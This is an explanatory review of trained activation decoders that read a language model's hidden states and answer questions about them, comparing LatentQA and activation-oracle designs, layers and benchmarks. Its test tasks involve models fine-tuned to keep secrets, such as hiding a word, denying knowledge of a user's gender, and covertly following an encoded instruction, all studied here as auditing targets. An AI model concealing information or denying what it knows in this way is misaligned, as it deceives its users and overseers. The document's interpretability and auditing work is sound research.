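# Architectures for feeding hidden states into trained natural-language decoders

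## What is a trained activation decoder, and what has to be decided when building one?

A trained activation decoder is a language model fine-tuned to take another language model's internal activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. The model under study is called the target model, and the decoder usually starts as a copy of it. For example, a researcher might record activation vectors while the target model processes a customer's message, give them to the decoder, and ask how the target model represents the customer or what instructions it was given. The decoder answers in a sentence or two.

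The technique belongs to interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Most older interpretability tools give narrow answers. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, returns a number or a label for one property that the researcher picked beforehand. The logit lens turns an intermediate activation into a single token of the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and someone still has to work out what each feature stands for. A decoder accepts any question and returns free text, but the user can't see the reasoning that led to its answer.

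### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, and a second step transforms each vector separately.

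Each step computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it. If *h* is the vector entering a layer at some position, and *u* is the sum of that layer's updates, the layer passes on *h* + *u*. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Here, an activation means the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer. A prompt of 50 tokens yields 50 activations at every layer, or about 200,000 numbers per layer in a model of this size. Layer numbers start at 0, so "after layer 1" means after the second layer. Papers often give a layer as a percentage of the model's depth.

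Because of attention, the activation at a token can hold much more than that token's meaning. For example, if a prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate and then asks what colour the sky is, the activations at the words of the question still carry traces of the instruction, since the model will use it when it replies. Even without an instruction in the prompt, what a model learned in fine-tuning may show up in its activations on text that never mentions it. Decoders are worth building because of these two kinds of unstated content.

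### One query from start to finish

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give that name to decoders trained on a broad mix of tasks. One of their tests shows each step of a query. The target model is a version of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-IT that an earlier team fine-tuned to play a guessing game. It gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never states it. The researchers send it the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" While it processes the prompt, a program saves the residual-stream vectors from halfway through the model's layers. The model's reply doesn't reveal the word and isn't used further.

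A second prompt goes to the decoder. It begins with the number of the layer the vectors came from, followed by one placeholder token for each saved vector. Karvonen and colleagues use ordinary question marks as placeholders. The prompt ends with the question, "What is the secret word in this text?" With three vectors from layer 18, the prompt would begin "Layer 18: ? ? ?".

The decoder initially processes the placeholders as an ordinary row of question marks. After its second layer, the program rescales each saved vector to the length of the decoder's own vector at the matching placeholder, then adds it to that vector. This step is the injection. From then on, the decoder computes as any language model does. Because the question comes after the placeholders, attention lets its tokens draw on the injected vectors. The decoder then writes its answer one token at a time, without ever receiving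 the words of the target model's prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the decoder in this example only on activations from the original Gemma, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned, secret-keeping version. An auditor who suspects a fine-tuned model of hiding something would likewise have a decoder for the base model and no labelled examples of what is hidden.

### Patchscopes and SelfIE, and why LatentQA added training

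Researchers put activations into language models' prompts before they trained models to interpret them. In 2024 Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes, and Chen and colleagues introduced SelfIE. Both methods insert a saved activation into an unmodified copy of the target model and let the copy continue the text, so they need no training data. For instance, to find out what currency the model associates with a country, a researcher runs the copy on "The official currency of" followed by a placeholder, and replaces the placeholder's activations with those of the country's name.

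*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, ICLR 2026; first circulated in 2024) attributes the weakness to a mismatch of inputs. A model's bottom layers normally receive token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any processing, but activations from the middle layers follow a different distribution. An unmodified copy has not been trained to take such activations as input to its bottom layers, and the results are often brittle. Pan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the copy on these activations.

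They compared the trained decoder with both predecessors, Patchscopes and SelfIE, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The comparison with Patchscopes covered six factual relations, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and averaged accuracy over the first 15 layers of the target model. The trained decoder did better on all six, by 38 percentage points on average. It also beat linear probes by 32 points on average, although the probes were trained for each task and did better on one relation, the position an athlete plays. The comparison with SelfIE tested whether the decoder could identify a hidden persona. They instructed the target model to pretend to be a famous figure, gave the decoder activations from only the user's side of the conversation, and had GPT-4 match the decoder's answers to a list of 25 names. The trained decoder beat SelfIE by 76 points on a mixed list and by 77 on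 a list of only scientists.

Gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance, though the team that built the winning system reported them. They also don't show that an untrained model is incapable of the task. Karvonen and colleagues found that untrained models scored close to chance on classification questions, but suspected this was due more to the prompt format than to a basic inability. Training helps in either case, because it teaches the decoder to expect activations and to answer in the form the question calls for.

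### How LatentQA trains a decoder

LatentQA is the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations, though later papers tend to use the name for the decoder as well. Pan and colleagues call their training method Latent Interpretation Tuning. Training requires activations paired with correct descriptions, but nobody can look at an activation and write down what it means, so Pan and colleagues produced activations whose meaning they had chosen in advance.

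Each example begins with a control, an instruction such as the one to talk like a pirate. A stimulus follows, which is an ordinary message such as the question about the sky. OpenAI's o1-preview model expanded the researchers' seed instructions into dialogues and wrote questions with answers to match: "How will the assistant speak?" "Like a pirate." The target model processes the dialogue, a program saves activations from layer 15, and the decoder receives those activations together with the question. Training then adjusts the decoder to maximise

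log *p*(answer | activations, question),

the log-probability that it gives to the prepared answer. The full set holds 16,732 examples, divided among goals, personas, and facts placed in the model's context.

If the decoder always received the activations at the control's tokens, it could learn to read the words of the instruction directly from them. Pan and colleagues therefore withheld those activations in some of the examples and passed on only the ones from the stimulus, or from the stimulus and the reply. In those examples, the decoder has to rely on whatever information attention carried forward from the instruction.

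The labels are still indirect, because they describe the instruction the researchers gave and are true of the activations only if the target model followed it. Pan and colleagues noticed that it sometimes didn't, so they worded the controls more forcefully and had a stronger model write the dialogues. They also concede that a decoder may hallucinate, since no ground truth exists for what an activation contains. They defend the decoder by citing its accuracy on questions with known answers, and experiments in which they used its gradients to push the target model towards a behaviour described in words. A decoder that had learned nothing real about the activations would presumably fail at both. This is a fair argument for the decoder's average quality, but it gives a user little help in judging a single answer.

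Karvonen and colleagues kept the training scheme and expanded the data to about one million examples. About 64,000 come from Pan and colleagues' dataset. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the remaining 600,000, the decoder receives activations from a stretch of text and has to predict the tokens that came before or after it. This last task needs no labels, so any text can be used to make more examples.

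### The recurring test tasks

A decoder can answer many questions by text inversion, which means reconstructing the input text from the activations and then answering from that text. Anyone with the prompt could answer these questions without a decoder, so the harder tests require the decoder to find something the prompt does not state explicitly. Cywiński and colleagues built the first three tasks below in 2025 as a benchmark for extracting secrets from models.

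- Taboo consists of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each fine-tuned to give hints about its own secret word without ever saying it. The decoder has to name the word from activations on a prompt in which the word does not occur.
- User Gender uses versions of the same Gemma model whose answers consistently suit a user of one gender, while the models deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The decoder has to say which gender it is, so guessing alone would be right about half the time.
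- In Secret Side Constraint, a version of Llama-3.3-70B receives an extra instruction written in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and follows it without revealing it. The decoder has to state the instruction in words.
- PersonaQA fine-tunes a model on invented biographies of 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food and a country of origin. The target model then processes only the words "My name is" and a name, and the decoder has to supply one of the attributes.
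- SynthSys, which Choi and colleagues released in 2025, contains conversations in which the target model has made an assumption about the user, for example about marital status or employment. The decoder receives activations from the user's message and picks the assumed value from a list of options.

The first four tasks depend on fine-tuning the target model, and in all but Secret Side Constraint, the answer exists only in the model's weights. SynthSys uses an ordinary model and takes its labels from the model's behaviour. Choi and colleagues kept a conversation only if the model's answers to several questions all fitted the same assumption about the user.

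### The headline results

On Taboo, the activation oracle of Karvonen and colleagues named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method (one that uses a model's internals). On Secret Side Constraint, the figures were 59% and 52%. The best earlier white-box method on both tasks was based on the logit lens. The oracle also outperformed the white-box methods on User Gender, where the best of them used SAEs.

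Taboo has 20 models, each with its own secret word, so each word accounts for five percentage points of the score. For every task, the researchers wrote two questions for the oracle by hand and reported the result for the one that did better on a separate set of validation prompts. On Secret Side Constraint, the oracle tended to answer in conversational sentences, so GPT-4.1 cut these down to the short phrase that the scoring requires. The scores for the competing methods are those published by Cywiński and colleagues. According to the main text, the oracle received activations from the whole prompt in all three tasks, but according to the appendix, Taboo went best with only the token that opens the assistant's turn, so it is unclear which input produced the 21%.

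Even so, the improvement from 4% to 21% on Taboo is large, and the oracle needed one question where the older pipelines used up to four stages. But it was still wrong about four times in five, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often guesses and was not trained to express doubt. The seven-point lead on Secret Side Constraint is much less impressive. The strongest black-box method, which starts a sentence such as "The secret is" and has the model finish it, did better than the oracle on one of the three tasks.

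Results on PersonaQA are similar. With the open-weight models, accuracy on open-ended questions rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for the full activation oracle. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The highest achievable accuracy on this test is unknown and may be low. In a related dataset, linear probes got only 25%, and the fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly but fell almost to chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form. The attributes may therefore not be firmly present in the activations. Haiku's higher score isn't evidence of a better design, because its oracle differed from the others in the target model, the training data and several parts of the architecture at once.

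### The choices a builder faces

The builder of a decoder has to choose which layer of the target model to save vectors from (the read layer) and which layer of the decoder to inject them into (the write layer). The query above rescaled the saved vector and added it to the decoder's own vector at the placeholder, but the program could have kept the saved vector's original length or replaced the decoder's vector instead. The builder also has to decide which of the decoder's weights to train. Most builders have used a LoRA adapter, a small set of trained low-rank matrices added to a model whose original weights stay frozen.

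The last decision is whether to give the decoder the whole activation. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) places an encoder between the two models. The encoder reduces each activation to 16 entries from a learned dictionary of concepts, and the decoder receives only those entries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses text as the bottleneck. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation, and a second, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic explains that the training score is the similarity between the rebuilt activation and the original. Unlike the other systems, which answer questions, this one produces a description.

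The table compares the designs. Layer 15 is the midpoint of the Llama models that LatentQA and the predictive concept decoder use. Norm matching means rescaling to the length of the decoder's own vector, as described above. A dash marks a blank, and the system may still include the step.

| System | Read layer | Write layer | Replace or add | Scaling of the injected vector | Trained weights | Bottleneck |
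|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 15 | 0 | Replace | No rescaling described | LoRA adapter on a copy of the target model | None |
| Activation oracles, open-weight models | 25%, 50% and 75% of depth in training; 50% in the main tests | 1 | Add | Norm matching | LoRA adapter on a copy of the target model | None |
| Activation oracle, Claude Haiku 3.5 | One middle layer | 0 | Replace | Normalised, then multiplied by a constant | All weights of the decoder | None |
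| Predictive concept decoder | 15 | 0 | Replace, following LatentQA | No rescaling described | Encoder and LoRA adapter together at first, then the adapter alone | 16 active concepts per token, out of 32,768 |
| Natural language autoencoder | – | – | – | – | Verbaliser and reconstructor, trained together | A written description |

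## How do activations become tokens in the decoder's prompt, and how many are needed?

Placeholder tokens in the decoder's prompt reserve positions for activations, so the decoder needs no separate input for them. If a researcher saves three vectors from layer 18 while the target model processes a film review, the decoder's prompt in Karvonen and colleagues' format would be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive review?" The vectors take the three placeholder positions in the order they had in the review.

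The injection is the work of a hook, a short function that a programmer attaches to one of the decoder's layers and that runs as soon as the layer has produced its output. Let *K* be the number of saved vectors, *v*ᵢ the *i*-th of them, and *h*ᵢ the decoder's own vector at the *i*-th placeholder. The hook changes

*h*ᵢ to *f*(*h*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ), for *i* = 1, …, *K*,

and leaves all other positions as they were. In LatentQA, *f* returns *v*ᵢ alone, while in activation oracles it returns *h*ᵢ plus a rescaled *v*ᵢ.

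In each later layer, attention gives every token a weighted sum of information from its own position and the earlier ones, roughly

Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *W* *h*ⱼ,

where *W* is a trained matrix and the weights *a*ⱼ add up to one. The tokens "positive" and "review" can thus put weight on the placeholders. Later placeholders can also draw on earlier ones, which allows the decoder to combine the three vectors before it reaches the question. While it writes the answer, each new token can go back to the placeholders directly.

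### Soft tokens and the text around them

An ordinary token enters a model as one of a fixed set of vectors, one for each entry in the vocabulary. An injected activation doesn't have to match any of these. It might combine a review's tone, its subject and the target model's prediction of the next word, a mixture that no vocabulary entry represents. Researchers call such an input a soft token. Each soft token takes up one position in the decoder's context, so supplying one layer's activations for every token in a 500-token text adds 500 placeholders to the prompt, and each additional layer adds another 500.

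The hook accepts any vector with the right number of entries. Karvonen and colleagues also wanted it to handle vectors that were never a model's activation at any token, such as the difference between two activations or the direction for one SAE feature.

Models that answer questions about images work in a similar way, and Pan and colleagues took both the idea for their task and their method of building a dataset from that field. But an image-language model usually also needs a learned projection, often just a matrix or a very small network, to convert each image vector before it enters the prompt. Its image encoder is a separate network, whose vectors may have a different number of entries and whose directions don't correspond to those the language model uses. A decoder that starts as a copy of the target model can omit the projection, because its vectors have the same size and the two models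 begin with the same weights. Training corrects the remaining mismatch between the layers.

The label "Layer 18" is sensible, and perhaps necessary, because activation oracles train on vectors from three depths in equal shares, and the same direction can have a different meaning early and late in a model. Vectors also tend to get longer with depth, but norm matching removes this clue, so without the label the decoder could infer the layer only from the vector's direction. LatentQA reads a single layer in training and uses no label. Karvonen and colleagues report no comparison with the label left out, so its contribution is unknown.

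The decoder's answer depends partly on how the question is worded. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, retrained the LatentQA decoder and asked it the same question in different words. Given activations from a phrase about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, the decoder named the New Zealand dollar when asked for "the monetary unit", but named the coin when asked for "the official currency". When the prompt wrongly asserted that the currency was the shekel, the decoder agreed. Across six kinds of facts, harmless rewording lowered accuracy by about four percentage points on average, and misleading suggestions lowered it more. The surrounding text evidently influences the answer along with the injected vectors, and sometimes overrides them.

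### Training for one position and for many

A decoder trained only on activations from whole prompts may do badly with a single vector, and vice versa. Karvonen and colleagues therefore mixed both kinds of input in all three parts of their training data.

| Training data | Examples | One position | Several positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the text before or after | 600,000 | Half of the examples | Half, in unbroken runs of up to 50 tokens |
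| Yes-or-no questions | 336,000 | Two thirds, from 1 to 5 tokens before the end of the text | One third, in runs of up to 50 tokens that stop 1 to 5 tokens before the end |
| LatentQA dialogues | 64,000 | About one sixth | The rest: whole segments of the dialogue, or windows of 2 or 3 tokens near the end |

The run lengths in the table come from the paper's appendix. For the prediction task, the main text gives an upper limit of 20, while the appendix gives 50. By the appendix's figures, slightly more than half of the million examples contain only one vector. Karvonen and colleagues didn't tune these proportions much and kept their first choice.

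The end positions vary because the decoder generalised poorly when the vector for a yes-or-no question always came from the same place, such as the token immediately before the end-of-text marker. Presumably it learned the peculiarities of that position. Picking a position at random from the last few tokens fixed the problem, although Karvonen and colleagues give no figures for the improvement. However, the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 used the final token for all its single-vector yes-or-no examples. It later did somewhat poorly on classification, which the team attributed to the learning rate. The fixed position could also have contributed, but no experiment separates the two effects.

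### Which positions should a user supply?

Karvonen and colleagues tested their trained oracles on activations from the whole prompt and from a single token chosen for each task. For Taboo and User Gender, they used the token that opens the assistant's turn, just before the target model replies. For Secret Side Constraint, they used the last token of the tag that marks the hidden instruction, and for PersonaQA, the last token of the person's name. The whole prompt gave better results on every task except Taboo.

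An oracle trained only on the LatentQA dialogues was a large exception, naming 4.4% of the secret words from the whole prompt and 21.6% from the single token. Choosing the position improved the result by as much as moving from the best earlier white-box method to the full activation oracle. This may be because the target model uses the secret word mainly when it prepares its next hint, so the other positions add little but noise. On User Gender, accuracy was highest with the last ten tokens, which include the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. It reached 0.995, compared with 0.970 for the whole prompt.

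These gains are harder to get in practice than in a benchmark. The researchers could see which positions worked because they had the right answers. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't run the same search, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend the whole prompt as the default.

Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves its clearest traces at the first few tokens of a text, even when the text is unrelated to the fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used the first ten tokens to examine six models that they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. They ran each model and its original version on a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other at those tokens, and asked the oracle what was happening in the text. An agent based on GPT-5 turned ten of the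 oracle's answers into a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. The average score was about 2 out of 5, which means that the agent found the topic but didn't notice that the advice was harmful. A specialised method for difference vectors scored the same after being tuned over about 100 trial runs. A higher score may not have been possible, since five of the six models behaved almost normally outside their topic.

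A single position seems to be too little for questions about a model's reasoning. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked the original activation oracle why Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, was about to backtrack, or give up a line of reasoning and revise it. The oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the last activation before the backtracking, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. As a text-only baseline, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B the full text and asked it the same question. The oracle matched this baseline at about 20 positions and beat it at 50.

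Testing only the last position would have made the oracle look useless for this task. The reasons for giving up an argument build up over many tokens, and no single vector has to contain them all. Still, 2.10 out of 5 is a low score, the test covers one model and one kind of question, and Bauer and colleagues call language-model judges noisy on open-ended answers. The lead over the baseline is also less informative because the oracle had been trained to answer questions of a similar form and the plain model had not.

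Bauer and colleagues also observed that decoder hallucination falls roughly linearly as the number of positions rises, but they publish no numbers to show how many positions a given reduction requires. In their own training they supplied a random subset of the available positions, instead of the unbroken runs and single tokens of the earlier recipe, and found no significant difference in the results. A user could therefore skip positions in long texts to save context.

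Single vectors are still useful. If the decoder answers correctly from one activation, the user learns that this activation contained enough information, which an answer based on a whole prompt can't show. In an informal trial, Karvonen and colleagues took a description of the film *Her* written by Qwen3-8B and asked the oracle, at individual tokens, whether the model was confident in the statement. Three of the description's 14 details were wrong. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were among the errors. Asking the model follow-up questions in plain text worked about as well, and the researchers did not pursue the idea further.

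### More positions also reveal more of the text

Every extra position gives the decoder another piece of the target model's input. With enough pieces, the decoder can answer by text inversion, and an evaluator who sees only the answer can't distinguish this from a report on what the target model computed. Li and colleagues are interested in a decoder only if it supplies what they call privileged information, which can be obtained from a model's internal states but not from black-box access such as prompting.

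They began with the six factual relations on which the LatentQA decoder had beaten Patchscopes by a wide margin. When they repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the decoder averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. But the ordinary model, given the original text and the question without any activations, also averaged 64%. With a Mistral model, the decoder reached 61% and the text-only version 68%. The decoder did better on a few relations, such as the sport an athlete plays, and worse on others. It did beat Patchscopes, but the test is weak evidence of how well the decoder interprets activations, because a model can pass it without them.

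Li and colleagues then measured how much of a text can be recovered from its activations. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its layer-15 activations, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share on a scale up to 100. The rebuilt text scored about 95, close to a verbatim copy, when the model used the activations at all positions. The score fell to 6 or 13, depending on the type of model, when it used only the last position. The model reproduced the phrase "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" exactly from all positions, but changed the date to September 23 when rebuilding the sentence from the last position.

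An unmodified Llama model then answered the factual questions from the rebuilt texts. It averaged 64%, the same as the decoder, with texts rebuilt from all positions, but reached only about 30% at best with texts rebuilt from one position. So text inversion is enough to explain the decoder's success when it receives all positions, which is also the setting that reduces hallucination and helps on most of the tests above. The experiment shows only that the text can be recovered from the activations, not that the LatentQA decoder recovers it. The network that rebuilt the texts was trained to do so on 8.8 million passages, whereas the decoder had no training in copying text.

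Activation oracles come closer to such training. In half of their 600,000 prediction examples, the decoder predicts the tokens before the supplied activations, so it practices recovering text that the target model has processed. In the other half it predicts the tokens after them, and Bauer and colleagues object that on ordinary web text this mostly requires knowing what came before. Karvonen and colleagues gave single vectors the larger share of the yes-or-no examples because many of those questions can be answered by text inversion once the decoder has the whole sequence.

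Restricting a decoder to activations from the user's message doesn't rule out text inversion either, because attention carries earlier text forward. Pan and colleagues' decoder scored 10.8 percentage points higher than GPT-4 at identifying a hidden persona, even though it had only activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 had both those messages and the target model's replies. But the system prompt, which GPT-4 never received, named the persona, and the activations at the user's words could contain a trace of that name. Recovering the name would help someone who can't see the system prompt, though it would tell the developer who wrote it nothing new.

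Extra positions also give the decoder information beyond the prompt's text. In User Gender and PersonaQA, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, yet activations from the whole prompt gave better results than those from one token. For example, a perfect copy of "My name is" and a name would not tell the decoder which sport that person likes.

### The PersonaQA dispute

Li and colleagues designed PersonaQA to separate what the target model has learned from what the decoder could guess. Their version has 72 invented people, with 500 biographies and interviews about each. They tested a decoder trained only on LatentQA data.

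The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the person's name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the same attributes among the people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. Everything in PersonaQA-Fantasy is made up, including the names, countries and sports. The table gives the accuracy of the LatentQA decoder on Llama models. For the third column of figures, the target model had learned the shuffled facts, but Li and colleagues scored the decoder's answers against the original facts.

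| Attribute | Original | Shuffled | Shuffled model, original facts | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 94% | 0% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 17% | 0% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Music genre | 33% | 6% | 49% | 0% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 36% | 0% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 42% | 0% |

The most damaging results are in the row for countries, where the decoder nearly always gave the country that the person's name suggests instead of the new one the target model had learned. It apparently recovered the name from the activations and supplied the rest from stereotypes. In the Fantasy version, where stereotypes are no help, it never got an answer right, although the target model could complete between 50% and 92% of statements about the invented people, depending on the attribute.

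Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They taught the fantasy facts to the decoder and used an ordinary Llama model, which had never encountered them, as the target. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, but this one gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. In those cases it attributed facts to the target model that only the decoder had learned.

The scores may also be low because the attribute isn't in the activations at all, since a model has little need to recall someone's favourite board game when it processes a bare introduction. The linear probes reached only 25% on an extended Fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers per attribute. Guessing would have scored roughly 10%, which suggests that the activations contain some information about the attributes, but not much. A decoder can't recover missing information, but it is still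 at fault if it answers "Pakistan" anyway, and the shuffled results are evidence that it does, whatever the probes find.

Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own test. The original dataset wasn't public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version for 100 invented people, with advice from the original's creators. As reported above, their oracles scored roughly 14% on open-weight models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Any one answer was often correct for only three to five of the 100 people, so naming the same food or country every time would usually score about 3% to 5%, well below 14%. Stereotypes about names can't explain the difference because the data was shuffled, and the prompt contains nothing to invert, so some information about the invented people must have come through the activations.

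The two results are compatible because the decoders were trained differently. Li and colleagues used a decoder trained only on LatentQA data. When Karvonen and colleagues tried such a decoder on Qwen3-8B, it also did poorly on PersonaQA, and adding the yes-or-no questions and the text prediction to the training brought large gains. The Haiku oracles don't fit this pattern, since they all scored about the same regardless of their training data.

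Karvonen and colleagues attribute the modest scores partly to the target models' brittle knowledge, since those models largely failed on yes-or-no questions. That would account for the oracle's scores if the activations lacked the facts, but the Llama and Qwen oracles answered the yes-or-no questions better than the fine-tuned models themselves. The activations must therefore have contained the facts to some extent, in a form that the target models failed to use when the question changed.

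Neither group has established what happens in the other 86% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues didn't score their oracle's wrong answers against the unshuffled facts, which would show whether it falls back on stereotypes as the older decoder did. They also left out the Fantasy version, the only one in which a lucky guess is practically impossible. An average over six attributes can also hide large differences between them. Li and colleagues found that a plain model with no activations and 32 attempts at each question named the right sport or board game 19% of the time in the shuffled data, but never the right food.

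### Questions that the text alone can't answer

Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce text inversion at its source, the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning into an earlier and a later part. Sonnet then wrote a question about the later part that would be hard to answer from the words of the earlier part, but plausible to answer from its activations. The decoder receives activations from the earlier part only. The method relies on Sonnet's judgement of whether a question meets both conditions, and its judgement of the second is close to a guess, because no one can check in advance what the activations contain.

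Bauer and colleagues also devised an evaluation in which the decoder receives activations from the same tokens twice, but the target model has processed different text before them each time. The decoder's answers should differ if it uses what attention has brought in from the context, but would be the same if it only recovers the words at the supplied positions. They consider this a relatively clean test and report a marked improvement on it with their new training. The test doesn't rule out that the decoder is recovering the earlier text through attention, as may have happened with Pan and colleagues' personas.

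The most direct control would be to train a second model on the same questions, with the text in place of the activations. Bauer and colleagues ran this once, early in their project, and the text-only model performed about as well as the decoder. They mention it in a footnote and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held across tasks, a decoder could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information and help to audit models other than the one it came from. But the decoder would have no advantage over a model that reads the transcript for monitoring what a model is doing.

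## Which layers of the target model should be read?

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so a prompt of 50 tokens yields 1,800 activations. A decoder that reads one layer receives only 50 of them. Builders usually choose a layer near the middle of the target model.

The way a language model is built partly explains the preference for middle layers. The vector that enters layer 0 is the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Attention adds little context in the first few layers, so an early activation at the word "bank" mostly identifies the word and may not yet show whether the text is about money or a river. The model turns the output of its last layer directly into probabilities for the next token. The last layers have to prepare the vector for that prediction, and other information may become harder to find in it. The middle layers should therefore be the best place to look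 for information about the user or a hidden instruction. Pan and colleagues also read from the middle, because they expect the activations there to be richest in meaning. This still leaves a wide range of layers, which only experiments can narrow down.

### LatentQA's sweep

Pan and colleagues tested all 25 combinations of five read layers and five write layers. Reading activations from layer 15 and writing them at layer 0 gave the best score, 1.013 (lower is better).

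They call this score a test loss in the text and a perplexity in the table's caption. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the prepared answers, where *p* is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct token, and

perplexity = exp(loss).

The score of 1.013 is almost certainly a loss rather than a perplexity. A perplexity that low would mean that the decoder typically gave the correct token a probability of about 99%, which isn't credible for free-form answers because they allow many wordings. A loss of 1.013 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.75 and a typical probability of 36%.

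A low loss shows that the decoder predicts the prepared answers well, including their wording, but not that it would find a secret that a model is keeping. The sweep also covered only five of the target model's 32 layers, so the best layer could be several layers away from layer 15. Karvonen and colleagues cite the sweep as their reason for treating 50% depth as a reasonable baseline, although their target models came from Llama and three other model families, and their Llama model was about nine times as large as the one in the sweep.

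### One oracle for several depths

Karvonen and colleagues trained their open-weight oracles on activations from three depths, 25%, 50% and 75%, which are roughly layers 9, 18 and 27 in Qwen3-8B. Each example contained activations from only one depth. They then varied the read layer without retraining the oracle. The table summarises the results, with a dash where they describe no test.

| Depth of the read layer | In the training data? | Classification questions | Secret-keeping tasks |
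|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 10% | No | Substantially worse | – |
| 25% | Yes | Strong | – |
| 33% | No | Strong | – |
| 50% | Yes | Strong | Better than 75% on all three |
| 66% | No | Strong | – |
| 75% | Yes | Strong | Worse than 50% on all three |

The good results at 33% and 66% mean that a builder doesn't have to train on every layer a user might want to read. However, both depths lie between depths the oracle was trained on. Each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so an activation at 33% has much in common with those a few layers before and after it. The experiment therefore tests interpolation, and the oracle did badly at the only two depths outside the trained range.

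Karvonen and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the weak results at 0% and 10% depth. Early activations may contain less of the information needed to answer the questions, or the oracle may fail on them because it wasn't trained on any. This experiment can't distinguish the two causes, but training an oracle on early layers could, because that would help only if the second cause is right.

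An older result suggests that early layers are good enough for some questions. Pan and colleagues' decoder outperformed Patchscopes on average across the first 15 layers, although it was trained only on layer 15. But the test used factual questions, which a decoder can answer by recovering the input text from the activations, and early activations identify the words of that text well.

The comparison of 50% with 75% is easier to interpret because both depths had the same share of the training data, so the amount of training can't explain why the oracle did worse at 75% on Taboo, User Gender and Secret Side Constraint. The secret was either weaker at 75% or in a form that was harder for the oracle to use. One possible reason is that these target models had learned to answer without revealing the secret, and by that depth they may already have been computing a reply that didn't reveal it. Karvonen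 and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Accuracy on classification questions differed little between read layers at 50% and 75% depth, so it would not have helped a builder choose between them. Information about a text's topic, language or sentiment seems to be available across much of the model. The choice of layer visibly affected results only on tasks far from the training data, which are the tasks an auditor will care about most.

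### A finer sweep on Qwen3-8B

Bauer and colleagues suspected that reading at 50% of a model's depth was too early, because they believed most features are found between 55% and 80%. They trained oracles for Qwen3-8B with different read layers, each on 50 million tokens and with three random seeds. They scored the oracles on AObench, their own suite of eleven evaluations, which includes Taboo, questions about a model's reasoning, and checks for vague or invented answers. They adjusted the scores so that guessing gives zero.

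Performance peaked at layer 22, about 62% of the way through the model, and was 0.025 higher there than at layer 18, the midpoint. That gain is about a tenth of the original activation oracle recipe's score of 0.244 on the same suite.

The 62% depth fits the earlier results, since it lies between the two depths that Karvonen and colleagues compared on the secret-keeping tasks. But the sweep covers only one model, and a small part of the best layer's lead in a sweep is usually due to chance. AObench also averages over very different tasks, which needn't all peak at the same layer. Bauer and colleagues warn that the best depth may vary with the model and the application. Their sweep supports starting a little above the midpoint but gives little reason to insist on layer 22.

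### Reading several layers at once

The oracles described so far receive one layer at a time, even those trained on three. A multi-layer oracle receives several layers at once. A query that reads *N* layers at *K* token positions works as follows.

1. The target model processes its prompt once, and a program saves the activations at the *K* positions from each of the *N* layers. This needs no additional run, because the model computes every layer anyway.
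2. The program arranges the *N* × *K* vectors in one row, grouped by layer. All *K* vectors from the first chosen layer come first, then all *K* from the second, and so on.
3. The decoder's prompt contains a placeholder for each vector, also grouped by layer. With three positions and two layers it might begin "Layer 21: ? ? ? Layer 22: ? ? ?", followed by the question.
4. The program injects each vector at its own placeholder, exactly as in a single-layer oracle.

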